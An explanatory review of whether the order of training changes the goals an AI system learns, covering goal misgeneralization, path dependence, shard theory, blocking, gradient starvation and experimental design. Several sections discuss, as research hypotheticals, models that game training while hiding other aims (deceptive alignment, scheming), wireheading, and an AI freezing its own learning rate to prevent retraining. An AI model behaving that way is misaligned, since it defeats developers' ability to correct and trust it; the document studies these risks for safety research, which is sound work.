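# Does the order of training change what an AI system ends up wanting? Curriculum and ordering effects in reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

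## Training order, learned goals and path dependence

Training order is the sequence of tasks, examples and rewards used to train a machine-learning system. Developers usually choose an order because it speeds up learning or raises the final scores. AI safety researchers also want to know whether the order affects what the system pursues in situations its training never covered, because nobody can test a system in every situation it will later face.

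Suppose a researcher rewards a simulated agent for reaching a red cross in a maze and, once it does that reliably, rewards it for reaching a red diamond instead. A second agent gets the same amount of practice on each task, but in the reverse order. Both learn to navigate mazes competently. The researcher then puts each agent in a maze with a blue cross and a black diamond. Neither object was rewarded in training, so the training didn't specify which to choose, and the two agents may choose differently. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than a hundred different sequences of this kind to find out how such choices depend on earlier training.

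### Rewards, policies and training stages

An agent here is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. In Brown and Young's mazes, the observation is a picture of the maze, and the actions are single moves up, down, left or right. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given an observation. A neural network with several million adjustable numbers, called weights, computes the policy. After every move, the environment returns a number called the reward, which is +1 when the agent reaches the goal object and −0.1 otherwise, so each extra move lowers the agent's total reward.

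Reinforcement learning adjusts those weights so that the policy collects more reward. Brown and Young used policy-gradient methods, in which the agent acts for a while under its current policy and the algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to make the better-rewarded actions more likely. Reward affects the policy only through these shifts. Their agents trained for three million steps on each goal. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, and the policy continues to produce moves in mazes that give no reward.

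Large language models are trained in a longer sequence of stages, called the training pipeline. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further on example answers. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better. Developers can train a separate reward model on those judgements and use its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning, or they can train the language model directly on the pairs, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Many recent systems are also trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

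Brown and Young note that developers intend some of these stages to shape the values the system will act on. Their examples are Constitutional AI, in which a written set of principles guides the feedback, and character training, which aims at a particular personality. Each stage starts from the weights left by the previous one, so early training can influence the finished model only through changes to the weights that survive every later stage.

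### What reward leaves open

High reward in training does not show which goal an agent has learned. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character gets past obstacles and enemies and earns a reward for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

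"Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, and they led to different behavior only in the new levels. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck, dies or does nothing sensible. An out-of-distribution test places a system in situations unlike those of training, where goals that used to look alike lead to different behavior.

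They also defined goal misgeneralization formally, by comparing two explanations of the path an agent takes through the test environment. One explanation is a mixture of goal-directed agents, each optimizing some possible reward function. The other is a mixture of "devices", policies that follow some rule without optimizing anything. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and if, on average, its paths are more probable under the mixture of agents than under the mixture of devices. Bayes' rule then ranks the candidate goals by their probability given the path, which is proportional to the path's probability under each goal times that goal's prior probability.

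This way of thinking suits a behavioural definition, in which a learned goal is what a system's choices consistently favour in situations where its training did not settle the choice. The definition requires no assumptions about experience or intent. But, as with all behavioural evidence, several descriptions may fit the same choices. Langosco and colleagues concede that the CoinRun agent might have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall, and they needed further experiments to favour "move right" over "move to the wall".

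Brown and Young apply much the same idea by counting. For each pair of objects, they run an agent through 100 mazes and record how often it reaches each object first and how often time runs out before it reaches either. Recording timeouts helps separate goals from skill. If one training order produces an agent that reaches neither object in half of its mazes, and the reverse order produces one that almost never fails, the order has changed competence. If both agents pick crosses over diamonds equally often when they do reach something, they have the same learned goal. Similarly, an agent that masters its tasks in half the time and then makes the same choices in new mazes has learned the same thing sooner. Two agents can also get identical scores on every training task and still choose differently when a new pair of objects appears.

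When two goals earn equal reward in training, something other than reward must determine which one an agent learns. Part of the explanation is inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape, although the reward had favoured neither. Researchers dispute whether training order can also determine which goal an agent learns.

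### Three claims that run together easily

People who say that training is "path dependent" may mean any of three things.

History dependence is the weakest of them. It means that the final system differs because the content of its earlier training differed. Brown and Young describe an agent that practised on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour. At the end, it still favoured blue objects and diamond-shaped objects far more than an agent that had practised only on the cross. But this comparison doesn't test the effect of order, because the first agent had practised on something the other had never met, and had practised for longer. Langosco and colleagues also changed the content of training when they put the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, which made the agent go for the coin far more often in the test. An experiment on order would use the same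 levels but put that 2% all at the beginning or all at the end of training.

An order effect exists when changing only the sequence of training, and not its content or amount, changes the final system. For example, Brown and Young report that reversing the order in which an agent is trained on two goals with a shared feature, such as a red cross and a red diamond, can considerably change its final preferences.

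Order effects and history dependence are different properties, and neither implies the other. If a learner's latest training wiped out the effects of everything before it, reversing its two tasks would completely change what it pursues, which is as large an order effect as possible. Yet replacing the first task with a third one would make no difference, because earlier training would leave no trace. If a learner instead added up everything it had ever been rewarded for, its whole history would affect what it pursues, but the order of that history would not. Brown and Young fitted a model of each kind to their agents' choices as rivals to their own account, one that uses only the last goal and one that ignores the order of the stages.

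Training is highly path dependent when small changes to the process, including its order, lead to large and lasting differences in how the final model generalises. For example, two runs might use the same mazes and the same goals and differ only in how a random number generator shuffled the first few thousand mazes. If one run produces an agent that follows colours and the other an agent that follows shapes, and further training does not bring the two together, then training is highly path dependent. Under low path dependence, similar training processes produce essentially the same model. Reversing two stages of three million steps each is a very large change by this standard, so even a dramatic difference between the cross-first agent and the diamond-first agent would not show whether training is highly path dependent.

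### Hubinger's two cases

The vocabulary of high and low path dependence in AI safety owes much to a talk by Evan Hubinger, published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He considered a model that looks well-behaved in training because it is gaming the training process to pursue some other aim. During training, such a model would act exactly like one that sincerely shared its developers' goal, so both would earn the same reward. Hubinger concluded that which model training produces must depend on inductive biases. Since nobody understands these well, he worked through two cases, one with high path dependence and one with low.

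If path dependence is high, different training runs can converge on very different models. Predicting the result then requires knowing which internal structures must exist before others can form, how many changes each path requires, and how much each change improves performance. If path dependence is low, similar training processes converge on essentially the same simple solution regardless of what happened early on, so one can predict the result from the data and a general account of what counts as simple.

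Hubinger offered evidence for both high and low path dependence. For high path dependence, he cited copies of BERT, an early language model, that were fine-tuned on the same data but sometimes performed completely differently on further tests. He added that reinforcement learning is notorious for runs that succeed while others with identical settings learn almost nothing. For low path dependence, he cited grokking, in which a small network performs poorly on an arithmetic task for a very long time and then converges on the exact algorithm, so the long early period seems not to have mattered. He also cited work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that the chance of reaching a given solution by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, was close to the chance of getting it by drawing weights at random and keeping those that perform well.

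The BERT and reinforcement-learning examples concern chance differences between runs that share one training recipe. They bear on how sensitive training is to small disturbances, but they do not compare two deliberately chosen sequences. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but he thought both high and low path dependence were real possibilities and described them as two ends of a continuum. He thought training would favour deceptive alignment in either case, though for different reasons.

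A later post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. It breaks this into narrower questions that researchers could test separately, such as how much runs with different random seeds differ, whether one can predict the final model by inspecting it halfway through training, and whether circuits (parts of the network that carry out particular computations) that form early survive to the end. The post groups such properties together on the hypothesis that they tend to occur together, but offers no proof of this.

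"Order" in that post mostly means the order in which a network acquires its internal features, not the order in which developers present the data, although changing the presentation is one obvious way to change the acquisition. At the extreme of high path dependence, a feature that forms early can remove the need for a competing feature that would have done the same job, and early circuits never disappear completely. At the extreme of low path dependence, making a network learn feature A before feature B instead of after it has no effect on the final model. In a second example of low path dependence, two runs seem to have settled into different solutions until a component that forms late destroys both. Measurements taken halfway through training would show strong path dependence, but it would be gone by the end.

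The post takes no firm side. One commenter objected to talk of a high or low path-dependence "world", arguing that some training processes are probably highly path dependent and others are not, and someone replied in agreement. If they are right, developers can partly choose how path dependent training is.

### Arguments about the path and about the end result

Carlsmith (2023) draws a related distinction in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training as a way of gaining power later, which he calls scheming. He separates arguments about the path that training takes from arguments about the final properties of the models it could produce. Arguments of the second kind don't depend on what the model was like earlier in training. One is that a schemer needs only a simple goal, which would favour it, and another is that it has to spend extra computation on plotting,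 which would count against it.

In the section *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith explains when the path taken by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) would be irrelevant. If SGD favours one type of model over another in something like a direct comparison, and can always find a way to the favoured type, then enough training will produce that type regardless of where it starts. Training might first build a model with long-term, power-seeking goals and then turn it into one that seeks only reward on the task at hand, because the second model wastes less computation. The change might equally run in the opposite direction if simplicity matters more than speed. Carlsmith's arguments about the path therefore assume that the order in which training builds models can have a lasting influence on the final model. He thinks most discussion of scheming makes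 that assumption without stating it.

In Carlsmith's account, the same corrective examples could do more good early in training than late. Before a model understands that it is in training, it will act on an unwanted goal, and developers can train against the behaviour. Once it understands, it might hide the goal instead. Carlsmith is cautious about relying on this, partly because pretraining on text may bring a model close to that understanding before the correction begins.

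### Shard theory

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope started the shard theory research programme in 2022. According to David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), it aims to explain the systematic relationship between an agent's reward schedule and the values it ends up with. Its advocates think a reward strengthens whichever computations were active shortly before it, making them more likely to run again in similar circumstances. They call these context-triggered influences on behaviour "shards".

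In Udell's example, a baby happens to get a lollipop into its mouth. The sugar strengthens whatever led to it, including a tendency to reach for bright red discs. If crying later brings a red disc within reach, the next reward strengthens the crying and the reaching together, building a larger set of habits around the original one. The baby's eventual goals depend on which accidents came first, because later rewards act on habits already in place.

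Early training can also have lasting effects because an agent's choices determine which rewards it encounters next. Udell describes someone who turns down a prestigious law school for fear that it would feed an egotistical streak. Because of their other values, the person avoids experiences that would strengthen a competing one. An artificial agent that developed a strong tendency towards one kind of object early in training might likewise rarely enter situations where it could learn to pursue another.

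*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a sympathetic but critical appraisal, accepts that an artificial agent's behaviour depends on its initial weights, learning algorithm, environment and training curriculum as well as on the reward function. It also accepts that computations that once led to reward may persist after the reward has changed. However, it argues that it is hard to derive predictions from shard theory that are both surprising and testable for agents trained purely by policy gradients.

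Shard theorists also expect value formation to be very path dependent, and they expect developers to be able to shape an agent's final values reliably by varying the schedule of rewards. These claims are in tension, because if every small disturbance in training mattered, developers could influence the agent's final values but could not reliably choose them. Both claims can be true only if the outcome depends much more on features of the path that developers control, such as which rewards come first, than on accidents such as the random initial weights.

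### What each position predicts about order

If training has low path dependence, the order in which a learner meets a well-mixed body of training material should affect how quickly it learns but have little effect on what it finally pursues. Completely reversing two separate stages is a harder case, because the cross-first and diamond-first agents finish on different data, and on this view the data determine the result. Proponents could accept that the two agents differ at that point, but would naturally predict that the difference fades when both get enough further training on crosses and diamonds mixed together.

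If path dependence is high, the difference should survive the mixed practice. Much smaller changes, even reordering individual mazes, should also be able to produce differences of comparable size.

A shard theorist would ask which colours and shapes were the first to precede reward, and which existing tendencies later rewards could strengthen. They would not be surprised by an order effect, but someone who knows the training schedule should be able to work out its pattern. Udell's eventual test of the theory is whether it can predict specific learned values from the reinforcement that produces them.

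## Why order could change a learned goal, and why it might not

A network's final weights are its starting weights plus all the small changes made during training. The same changes add up to the same total in any order, so order matters only if earlier training alters the changes that later training makes. A few examples small enough to work by hand show how this happens and when further training undoes it.

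### Two gradient steps in opposite orders

Let θ be the weights of a network, and let A and B be two training tasks. Each task has a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. (In reinforcement learning, the loss can be the negative of the expected reward.) The gradient g_A lists how fast A's loss rises as each weight increases, so a training step on A moves the weights in the opposite direction, from θ to θ − ηg_A, where the step size η is a small number the developer chooses.

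Suppose training starts at θ₀ and takes one step on A and then one on B. The step on A moves the weights by −ηg_A. At the new point, B's gradient is no longer exactly g_B, because the loss is curved. The curvature matrix H_B, also called the Hessian, records how B's gradient responds when the weights move: multiplying it by a small movement gives the resulting change in the gradient. Here the change is −ηH_B g_A, so the step on B follows g_B − ηH_B g_A, and the weights end at about

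θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A.

The reverse order gives the same expression with the letters exchanged:

θ_BA ≈ θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves this formula for losses that are smooth enough near θ₀, with an error of at most a constant times η³. The term H_B g_A measures how much a step on A changes the gradient of B, and H_A g_B measures how much a step on B changes the gradient of A. The order matters to the extent that these two terms differ.

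Suppose a model has a single weight w. Task A pulls w towards 1, with loss ½(w − 1)², and task B pulls it towards −1, with loss ½(w + 1)². Both curvatures equal 1. Starting at w = 0 with η = 0.1 and taking one step on each task, the A-first run goes to 0.1 and then to −0.01, while the B-first run ends at +0.01. The A-first result minus the B-first result is −0.02, exactly as the formula predicts, and each run ends slightly closer to the target of the task it trained on last.

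The difference vanishes if both losses are straight slopes, because a training step then changes neither gradient. It also vanishes if the two tasks depend on separate weights, since both terms are then zero. The terms can also be non-zero and cancel, as they do for two bowl-shaped losses that share a lowest point and curve along the same directions.

If η is 0.001, then η² is only one millionth, but order can still matter because a training stage contains many steps, and each step on A alters every later step on B. A run with K steps on each task has K² pairs of one A step and one B step, so putting all of A before all of B, instead of the reverse, makes a difference of about K²η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B). Alternating A, B, A, B instead of B, A, B, A makes a difference of only about Kη²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B). With a thousand steps on each task, reversing the blocks therefore has about a thousand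 times the effect of reversing the alternation. One experiment could find a large effect from reversing whole stages while another finds almost none from reshuffling, and both results could be correct.

This estimate holds only while the weights stay close enough to θ₀ that the gradients and curvatures there still approximate those at the current weights. Sweeney used the formula to predict which order of fine-tuning would give a language model the lower loss. The predictions were right 98.1% of the time after one step per source and 73.1% after twenty.

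The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Most developers use optimizers such as AdamW, which update the weights using a running average of recent gradients, known as momentum. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that the order difference is then generally proportional to η instead of η². With a common momentum setting, the first gradient in a 16-step window has had 81.5% of its full influence on the weights by the end of the window, while the last has had only 10%. However, the effect is local to such windows, and independent reshuffling can average it out over a longer run.

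Even if training order changes an agent's weights, it may not change the agent's goal. To a first approximation, the change in any quantity we might test, such as the agent's tendency to choose crosses over diamonds, is the dot product of the weight difference and that quantity's gradient with respect to the weights. Two agents have the same learned goal if their weights differ only in directions that hardly affect their choices.

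### Blocking

Psychologists have long known of an order effect in animal learning called blocking, which Leon Kamin made famous. If an animal first learns that a light precedes food, and the experimenter then adds a tone to the light, the animal learns little or nothing about the tone because the light already predicts the food.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule explains this with simple arithmetic. Each cue has a value V, and the prediction on any trial is the sum of the values of the cues present. After the trial, each cue that was present changes by

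ΔV = k(λ − sum of values present),

where λ is the reward, here 1, and k is a learning rate that reflects how noticeable, or salient, the cue is. The term in brackets is the prediction error. Cues that were absent keep their values. Assume that cues A and B are equally salient and that both values start at 0.

Two learners get the same two kinds of trial in opposite orders. The first trains on A alone until A's value reaches 1 and the error disappears. When B is then added, the cues already predict a total of 1, so nothing changes, and the values end at 1 for A and 0 for B. The second learner starts with A and B together. Both values rise until each reaches 0.5 and the error disappears. Training on A alone then raises A from 0.5 to 1, while B, which is absent from these trials, stays at 0.5.

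The two results imply different choices. Suppose A is the colour red, B is the shape of a cross, and an agent picks whichever object has the higher total value. The agent that began with red objects in general is indifferent between a blue cross and a blue square, while the agent that began with red crosses picks the cross. If the agents make choices like this consistently, they have learned different goals under the behavioural definition.

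Mixing the two kinds of trial removes the difference. At (1, 0.5), the two cues together predict 1.5, which is too high, so a trial with both lowers both values. A trial with A alone then restores A's value but leaves B's unchanged. B's value falls a little each round until it reaches 0, because (1, 0) are the only values that predict both kinds of trial correctly. Mixed training run to convergence therefore ends at (1, 0) from either starting point. The agent that began with pairs kept its extra liking for crosses only because its later training left out the pairs that would have corrected the error.

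### Two stages that share a feature

The maze example at the start of this report has a similar structure, since a red cross and a red diamond share their colour. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) provides the mathematics for a simple version of it. The paper studies a linear model, whose prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs, trained to convergence on one task after another. Infinitely many settings of the weights fit each task perfectly. Gradient descent finds the one closest to where it started, so each stage makes the smallest change to the weights that satisfies the current task.

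The features "cross", "red" and "diamond" have weights a, b and c, all starting at 0. The cross stage rewards a red cross, so it requires a + b = 1. The diamond stage rewards a red diamond, so it requires b + c = 1.

If the cross stage comes first, the smallest change splits the credit equally and gives (1/2, 1/2, 0). The diamond stage then starts with b + c = 1/2 and adds the missing 1/2, again split equally, to reach (1/2, 3/4, 1/4). The reverse order ends at (1/4, 3/4, 1/2).

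| Training | Cross (a) | Red (b) | Diamond (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross stage, then diamond stage | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Diamond stage, then cross stage | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Stages alternated until both requirements hold | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

If these learners then choose between a blue cross and a black diamond, the cross-first learner values them at 1/2 and 1/4 and picks the cross, while the diamond-first learner picks the diamond. Each prefers the shape it was trained on first, whereas in the single-weight example the last task had more influence. Red already predicted half of the reward when the later stage began, so the new shape gained only half as much value as it would have if red had started at zero, which is a partial form of blocking. In the single-weight example, the two tasks pulled the same weight in opposite directions, so the later one partly overwrote the earlier. Whether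 early or late training has more influence therefore depends on how the tasks overlap. Brown and Young's latent policy gradient model, described in a later section, is an attempt to predict such preferences in maze agents.

After the cross-first learner's two stages, a + b equals 5/4, which is 1/4 too high. Repeating the two stages in the same order reduces the excess to 1/16, and each further round divides it by four. Both learners approach (1/3, 2/3, 1/3), the smallest set of weights that meets both requirements, and the preference between the two shapes disappears.

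Evron and colleagues prove that if a single set of weights can solve every task, no stage can take such a learner further from the smallest set that does. Repeating the tasks in a cycle brings the learner ever closer to that set. If the tasks contradict each other, no set of weights solves them all, and each round ends with the weights its last stage produced.

However, the learner can approach the joint solution arbitrarily slowly. The researchers' upper bound, which falls towards zero at a known rate as training continues, applies only to the average error over tasks already seen. Suppose that in the blocking example cue B is faint and enters the model at a tenth of the strength of A. A learner that trains on the pair first and then on A alone ends with a weight of about 0.099 on B. It overpredicts the reward for the pair by less than 0.01, which a developer might well ignore. Each further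 round of both tasks removes only about 1% of B's weight, so halving it takes roughly 70 rounds. If B then appears at full strength in a new situation, the leftover preference is ten times as large as the error that training had to correct, so good performance on every training task does not show that the effects of order have gone.

Revisiting tasks also removes only the differences that training on those tasks can change. Suppose an even earlier stage rewarded crosses regardless of colour, which set a = 1, and was never repeated. Alternating the red-cross and red-diamond stages then leads to (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), whichever comes first. The final result still depends on the training history, because the earlier stage permanently changed it, but not on the order of the two later stages.

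### Why a nonlinear network carries no such guarantee

*The Order Is The Message* (2026) states the usual view that training order doesn't affect the final solution when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but can determine which basin of the loss a neural network's weights settle into. Convexity alone doesn't guarantee that order won't matter, because every stage in the examples above had a convex loss and a single pass still left an order effect. Training must also cover all the tasks together and run to convergence, and if many settings fit equally well, the learners must start from the same weights.

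In a linear model, a given input always moves the weights along the same line. The weight settings that satisfy a task form a single flat surface, so alternating between two tasks in training leads to the settings where their surfaces meet. In a nonlinear network, the direction of movement depends on the current weights, and the settings that satisfy a task may lie in separate regions.

A model with one weight shows the consequence. Suppose stage A has the loss ¼(w² − 1)² − 0.1w and stage B has the loss ¼(w² − 1)² + 0.1w. Each loss has two valleys, one near w = 1 and one near w = −1, with a hump between them. The last term tilts A slightly towards the positive side and B slightly towards the negative side. Both runs start at w = 0. Training on A first takes the weight to about 1.05, and stage B then moves it back only to about 0.95, because the tilt is too weak to push it over the hump. With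 B first, the weight ends at about −0.95. If both runs then train on the two losses together, one moves to 1 and the other to −1. Both points are minima with the same combined loss, so further training of this kind would not bring the runs together.

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes the same picture in general terms. If a network has stable clusters of solutions, the effect of a small push towards another cluster fades as training continues, while the effect of a push strong enough to cross the ridge between them lasts. The post also gives a reason to doubt that real networks are like this. In one dimension, the only path from −1 to 1 goes over the hump. With millions of weights, there may be many paths around it, and solutions that look very different may be connected by paths where the loss stays low.

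Nonlinearity thus makes a permanent order effect possible, but it does not make it likely. *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) reports that in language models, the trace of order along the direction H_B g_A − H_A g_B fades with further training. Models trained in different orders could still differ in other directions, so this result does not settle whether the effect of order is permanent.

### Gradient starvation

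An effect closely related to blocking occurs in neural network classifiers. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for it and studied it in a simplified network with two useful features, one present in every example of a class and the other in only some. As the network learned the frequent feature, it learned the rarer one more slowly.

The cause is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. For a choice between two classes, the strength of the training signal from an example is 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the network's margin, a measure of how confidently it gives the right answer. At the start m is 0 and the signal is 0.5. Once one feature has raised the margin to 5, the signal is about 0.007, roughly 75 times weaker. All the features in the example share this signal, so a feature the network has not yet learned now receives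 almost none of it, even if it would have predicted the class equally well or better. The signal never reaches zero, as it can with the squared error of the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) demonstrated the effect with a small network that separated two classes of points in a plane. In one version, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, leaving a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through. The network now relied only on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary. It returned when the researchers used their method, spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights and so stops the network from becoming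 ever more confident based on one feature.

They also proved that when two features tend to affect the same examples, strengthening the stronger one makes the trained network respond less to the weaker one. For alignment, the worry would be that a convenient proxy for the intended goal, such as "go right" in CoinRun, earns so much of the reward early on that the intended goal never receives much training.

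But the theorem is about the strength of features, not the order in which they appear in training. Pezeshki and colleagues proved it for a linearised network, in which the outputs change in proportion to the weights, with a small penalty on large weights. Under those conditions the loss has a single lowest point, and training reaches it with any order of the same data if it continues on all of the data for long enough. The weaker feature is therefore neglected equally whether it came first or last.

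Starvation turns an early lead into a lasting difference only if at least one other condition holds. Training may stop before the starved feature catches up, which is likely when its signal has shrunk by a factor of 75. The network may be nonlinear enough for the early feature to shape all the later features that build on it. Or the later data may contain no examples in which the two features point to different answers, so relying on the early feature never produces an error. Developers can address this last condition by adding such examples, and the CoinRun agent's response to a small share of randomly placed coins suggests that even a few can help.

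### When the agent chooses its own experience

The discussion so far assumes that the trainer decides what the learner sees. This is true when a language model is pretrained, because the next passage of text is the same whatever the model predicted for the last one. In reinforcement learning, the learner's earlier choices determine which rewards come next, as in Udell's law-school example. Early training can therefore change the content of later training, even if the developer prepared the same episodes in both orders.

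In a hypothetical task, an agent must enter one of two rooms in each of 1,000 episodes. The left room always holds a reward of 1. The right room holds a reward of 10 in half the episodes and nothing in the rest. The agent looks into each room once at the start. It then tracks the average reward it has received in each room and enters the one with the higher average, except that it tries the other room at random an average of once per 1,000 episodes.

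If the 500 episodes with an empty right room come first, the agent finds nothing on the right, records an average reward of 0 there, and learns to go left. The right room has a reward in the remaining 500 episodes, but the agent has only a 0.001 chance of entering it in each one. The chance that it never enters the right room in those episodes is 0.999^500, or about 61%. In that case, it finishes training still going left for a reward of 1.

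If the order is reversed, the agent finds 10 on its first visit to the right room and keeps going back. When the room later empties, the right room's average falls gradually from 10 towards 5, but never below the left room's average of 1. The agent is still going right when training ends, which earns five times as much as going left over a mixture of full and empty episodes.

The averages do not depend on order. If the developer had made the agent visit both rooms in every episode, the agent would have recorded 5 for the right room and 1 for the left in either order. The order effect comes entirely from the agent's choices, and it can occur without curvature, shared features or a neural network.

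Policy-gradient methods have the same weakness. Each action contributes to the average update in proportion to how likely the policy is to take it, so once an early habit has made an action rare, training on that action nearly stops. Deep reinforcement learning adds other complications, including primacy bias, the excessive influence of an agent's earliest experiences.

Against all this stands a classical theorem about Q-learning, a method that stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward for taking action a in situation s. In the tabular version, every combination of situation and action has its own entry in a table. After each move, the method shifts the entry a fraction α of the way towards

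r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The theorem states that these estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1, whatever the table contained at the start and in whatever order the agent gained its experience. This is low path dependence in its purest form.

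The theorem requires a finite table, a fixed environment, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and an agent that never stops trying every action in every situation. The agent that settled on the left room nearly violates the last condition. If it tried the other room in one episode out of twenty, the chance of missing the reward for 500 episodes would fall below one in a billion, and the early habit would break.

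The guarantee is of limited help in understanding learned goals. Changing the reward from crosses to diamonds changes the environment, so the theorem applies again to the last stage, which alone determines the outcome if it lasts long enough. More importantly, a table does not generalise. Training on red crosses leaves the entry for a blue cross at its initial value, because the agent never visited that situation. Neural networks do generalise, which is why the question of learned goals arises for them, but the theorem does not cover them.

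### Would early values starve later ones?

These mechanisms came up in an exchange about wireheading, in which an AI system takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In that exchange, under his post *Stable Pointers to Value*, Abram Demski argued that no feedback can count against a system that models the true source of its reward, because such a system will always predict the reward at least as well as one that has learned the intended goal.

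A commenter replied that the timing of rewards may matter more than what gets rewarded. If an agent forms its first values around making diamonds and only later finds out that it is in training, updates that might have built a desire for reward itself could be "gradient-starved into basically nothing". The commenter admitted that this rebuttal was not conclusive.

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* proposes a training plan based on a similar idea, in which developers reward an agent for approaching diamonds. They also swap other objects into the same scenes and penalise the agent for approaching those, so that it doesn't learn to seek gems or shiny things in general. As in Carlsmith's account, the correction comes early, before the agent knows enough about its training to game it.

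Demski disagreed, though with low confidence. He thought that deep networks may train in a nearly linear regime, where it is closer to the truth to say that "all the hypotheses are around at the beginning". A piece of data would then produce much the same gradient whenever it arrived, and almost all of a training step's influence would be immediate. He said this might be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning. He agreed that the question was worth studying, since developers might avoid some failures by fixing certain values early, before a system is sophisticated enough to reason about its training.

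In the notation of the two-step derivation, Demski's claim is that H_B g_A and H_A g_B are small. They would be if the loss itself were nearly linear over the region that training covers. But then the gradient would stay about the same size after the network had learned the task, and in real training it shrinks as errors shrink. "Nearly linear" more commonly means that the network's outputs change in proportion to changes in its weights, and order can still matter in that case. The blocking example and the red-cross example are both exactly linear in this sense, and both showed an order effect after a single pass through their stages. Pezeshki and colleagues proved their starvation theorem in the same regime. Near-linearity supports Demski's conclusion only if we also assume that training keeps returning to all the relevant data until the errors are gone.

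The commenter's argument also depends on a demanding assumption. Starvation protects the early value only as long as making diamonds earns about as much reward as anything else the agent tries. If the agent ever interferes with its reward signal and receives far more reward than usual, the prediction error is large, and the update strengthens whatever led to the interference. Although developers usually want agents to explore, the early value must therefore keep this agent from trying actions of that kind, as the early habit kept the other agent out of the right-hand room.

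The commenter's last reply also relied on the agent's choices. If an AI system that cares about diamonds learns about its training process and immediately sets its learning rate to zero, its values will never change again, whatever data the developers have prepared. The commenter took this to show that the near-linearity argument proves too much, but allowed that it might be right in spirit. The example works however linear the network is, but it assumes that the system can act on its own training. If it can't, the answer depends on how often later training revisits the situations in which the competing goals lead to different rewards.

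## What an experiment must show, and how much models differ by chance

The toy examples show that training order can have a lasting effect on what a system pursues, but not how often this happens in practice. To find out, researchers have to train real systems in different orders. Suppose task A rewards a maze agent for reaching a red square and task B rewards it for reaching a blue circle. One group of agents trains on A and then B, another on B and then A. The researchers then offer each agent a red triangle and a blue triangle, neither of which appeared in training, and record how often it goes to the red one. A difference between the groups could have several causes besides high path dependence, and each needs a separate test.

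### Eight tests

1. Both groups must train on the same mazes for the same number of steps. Otherwise the gap may reflect what the agents practised, or how long they practised it, which is history dependence.
2. Both groups must finish equally good at A and at B. Networks often lose an earlier skill while learning a later one, so the AB agents may simply have forgotten part of A.
3. The groups must differ in which object they choose, not in how well they get there. An agent that gets lost on the way to blue objects will end up at red ones more often without favouring them.
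4. The gap must be larger than chance differences between runs that share an order. Each run starts from a seed, a number that sets off the program's random number generator and thereby fixes the initial weights, the shuffling of the data, or both.
5. A third group, the interleaved control, must train on A and B mixed together. Without it, nobody can tell whether the AB order created a liking for red or the BA order weakened one that these tasks normally produce.
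6. The gap must survive further training that is identical for both groups. If it doesn't, the agents may only have been following whatever they practised last.
7. The preference must hold across situations, including other shapes, other shades and mazes where the red object is farther away. An agent that prefers red triangles but avoids red stars has learned something narrower than a goal of reaching red things.
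8. A small change of order must be enough. Instead of reversing whole stages, the researchers could move the first 1% of B in front of A, or reshuffle the mazes within each stage.

An experiment that only reverses whole stages can still demonstrate a lasting order effect, but not high path dependence.

### Ten runs of each order

Suppose the AB agents pick the red object 70% of the time on average and the BA agents 50%, with ten runs in each group. How much this 20-point gap means depends on how widely runs of the same order differ. If the standard deviation between runs is s, the standard error of the gap is

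√(s²/10 + s²/10) ≈ 0.45s.

With a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error is about 2.2 points and the gap is about nine standard errors, far more than chance would produce. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is about 11 points and the gap is under two standard errors. Even if order had no effect, two groups of ten runs would then differ by at least this much about 9% of the time. The researchers would need 29 runs of each order for the same gap to equal three standard errors.

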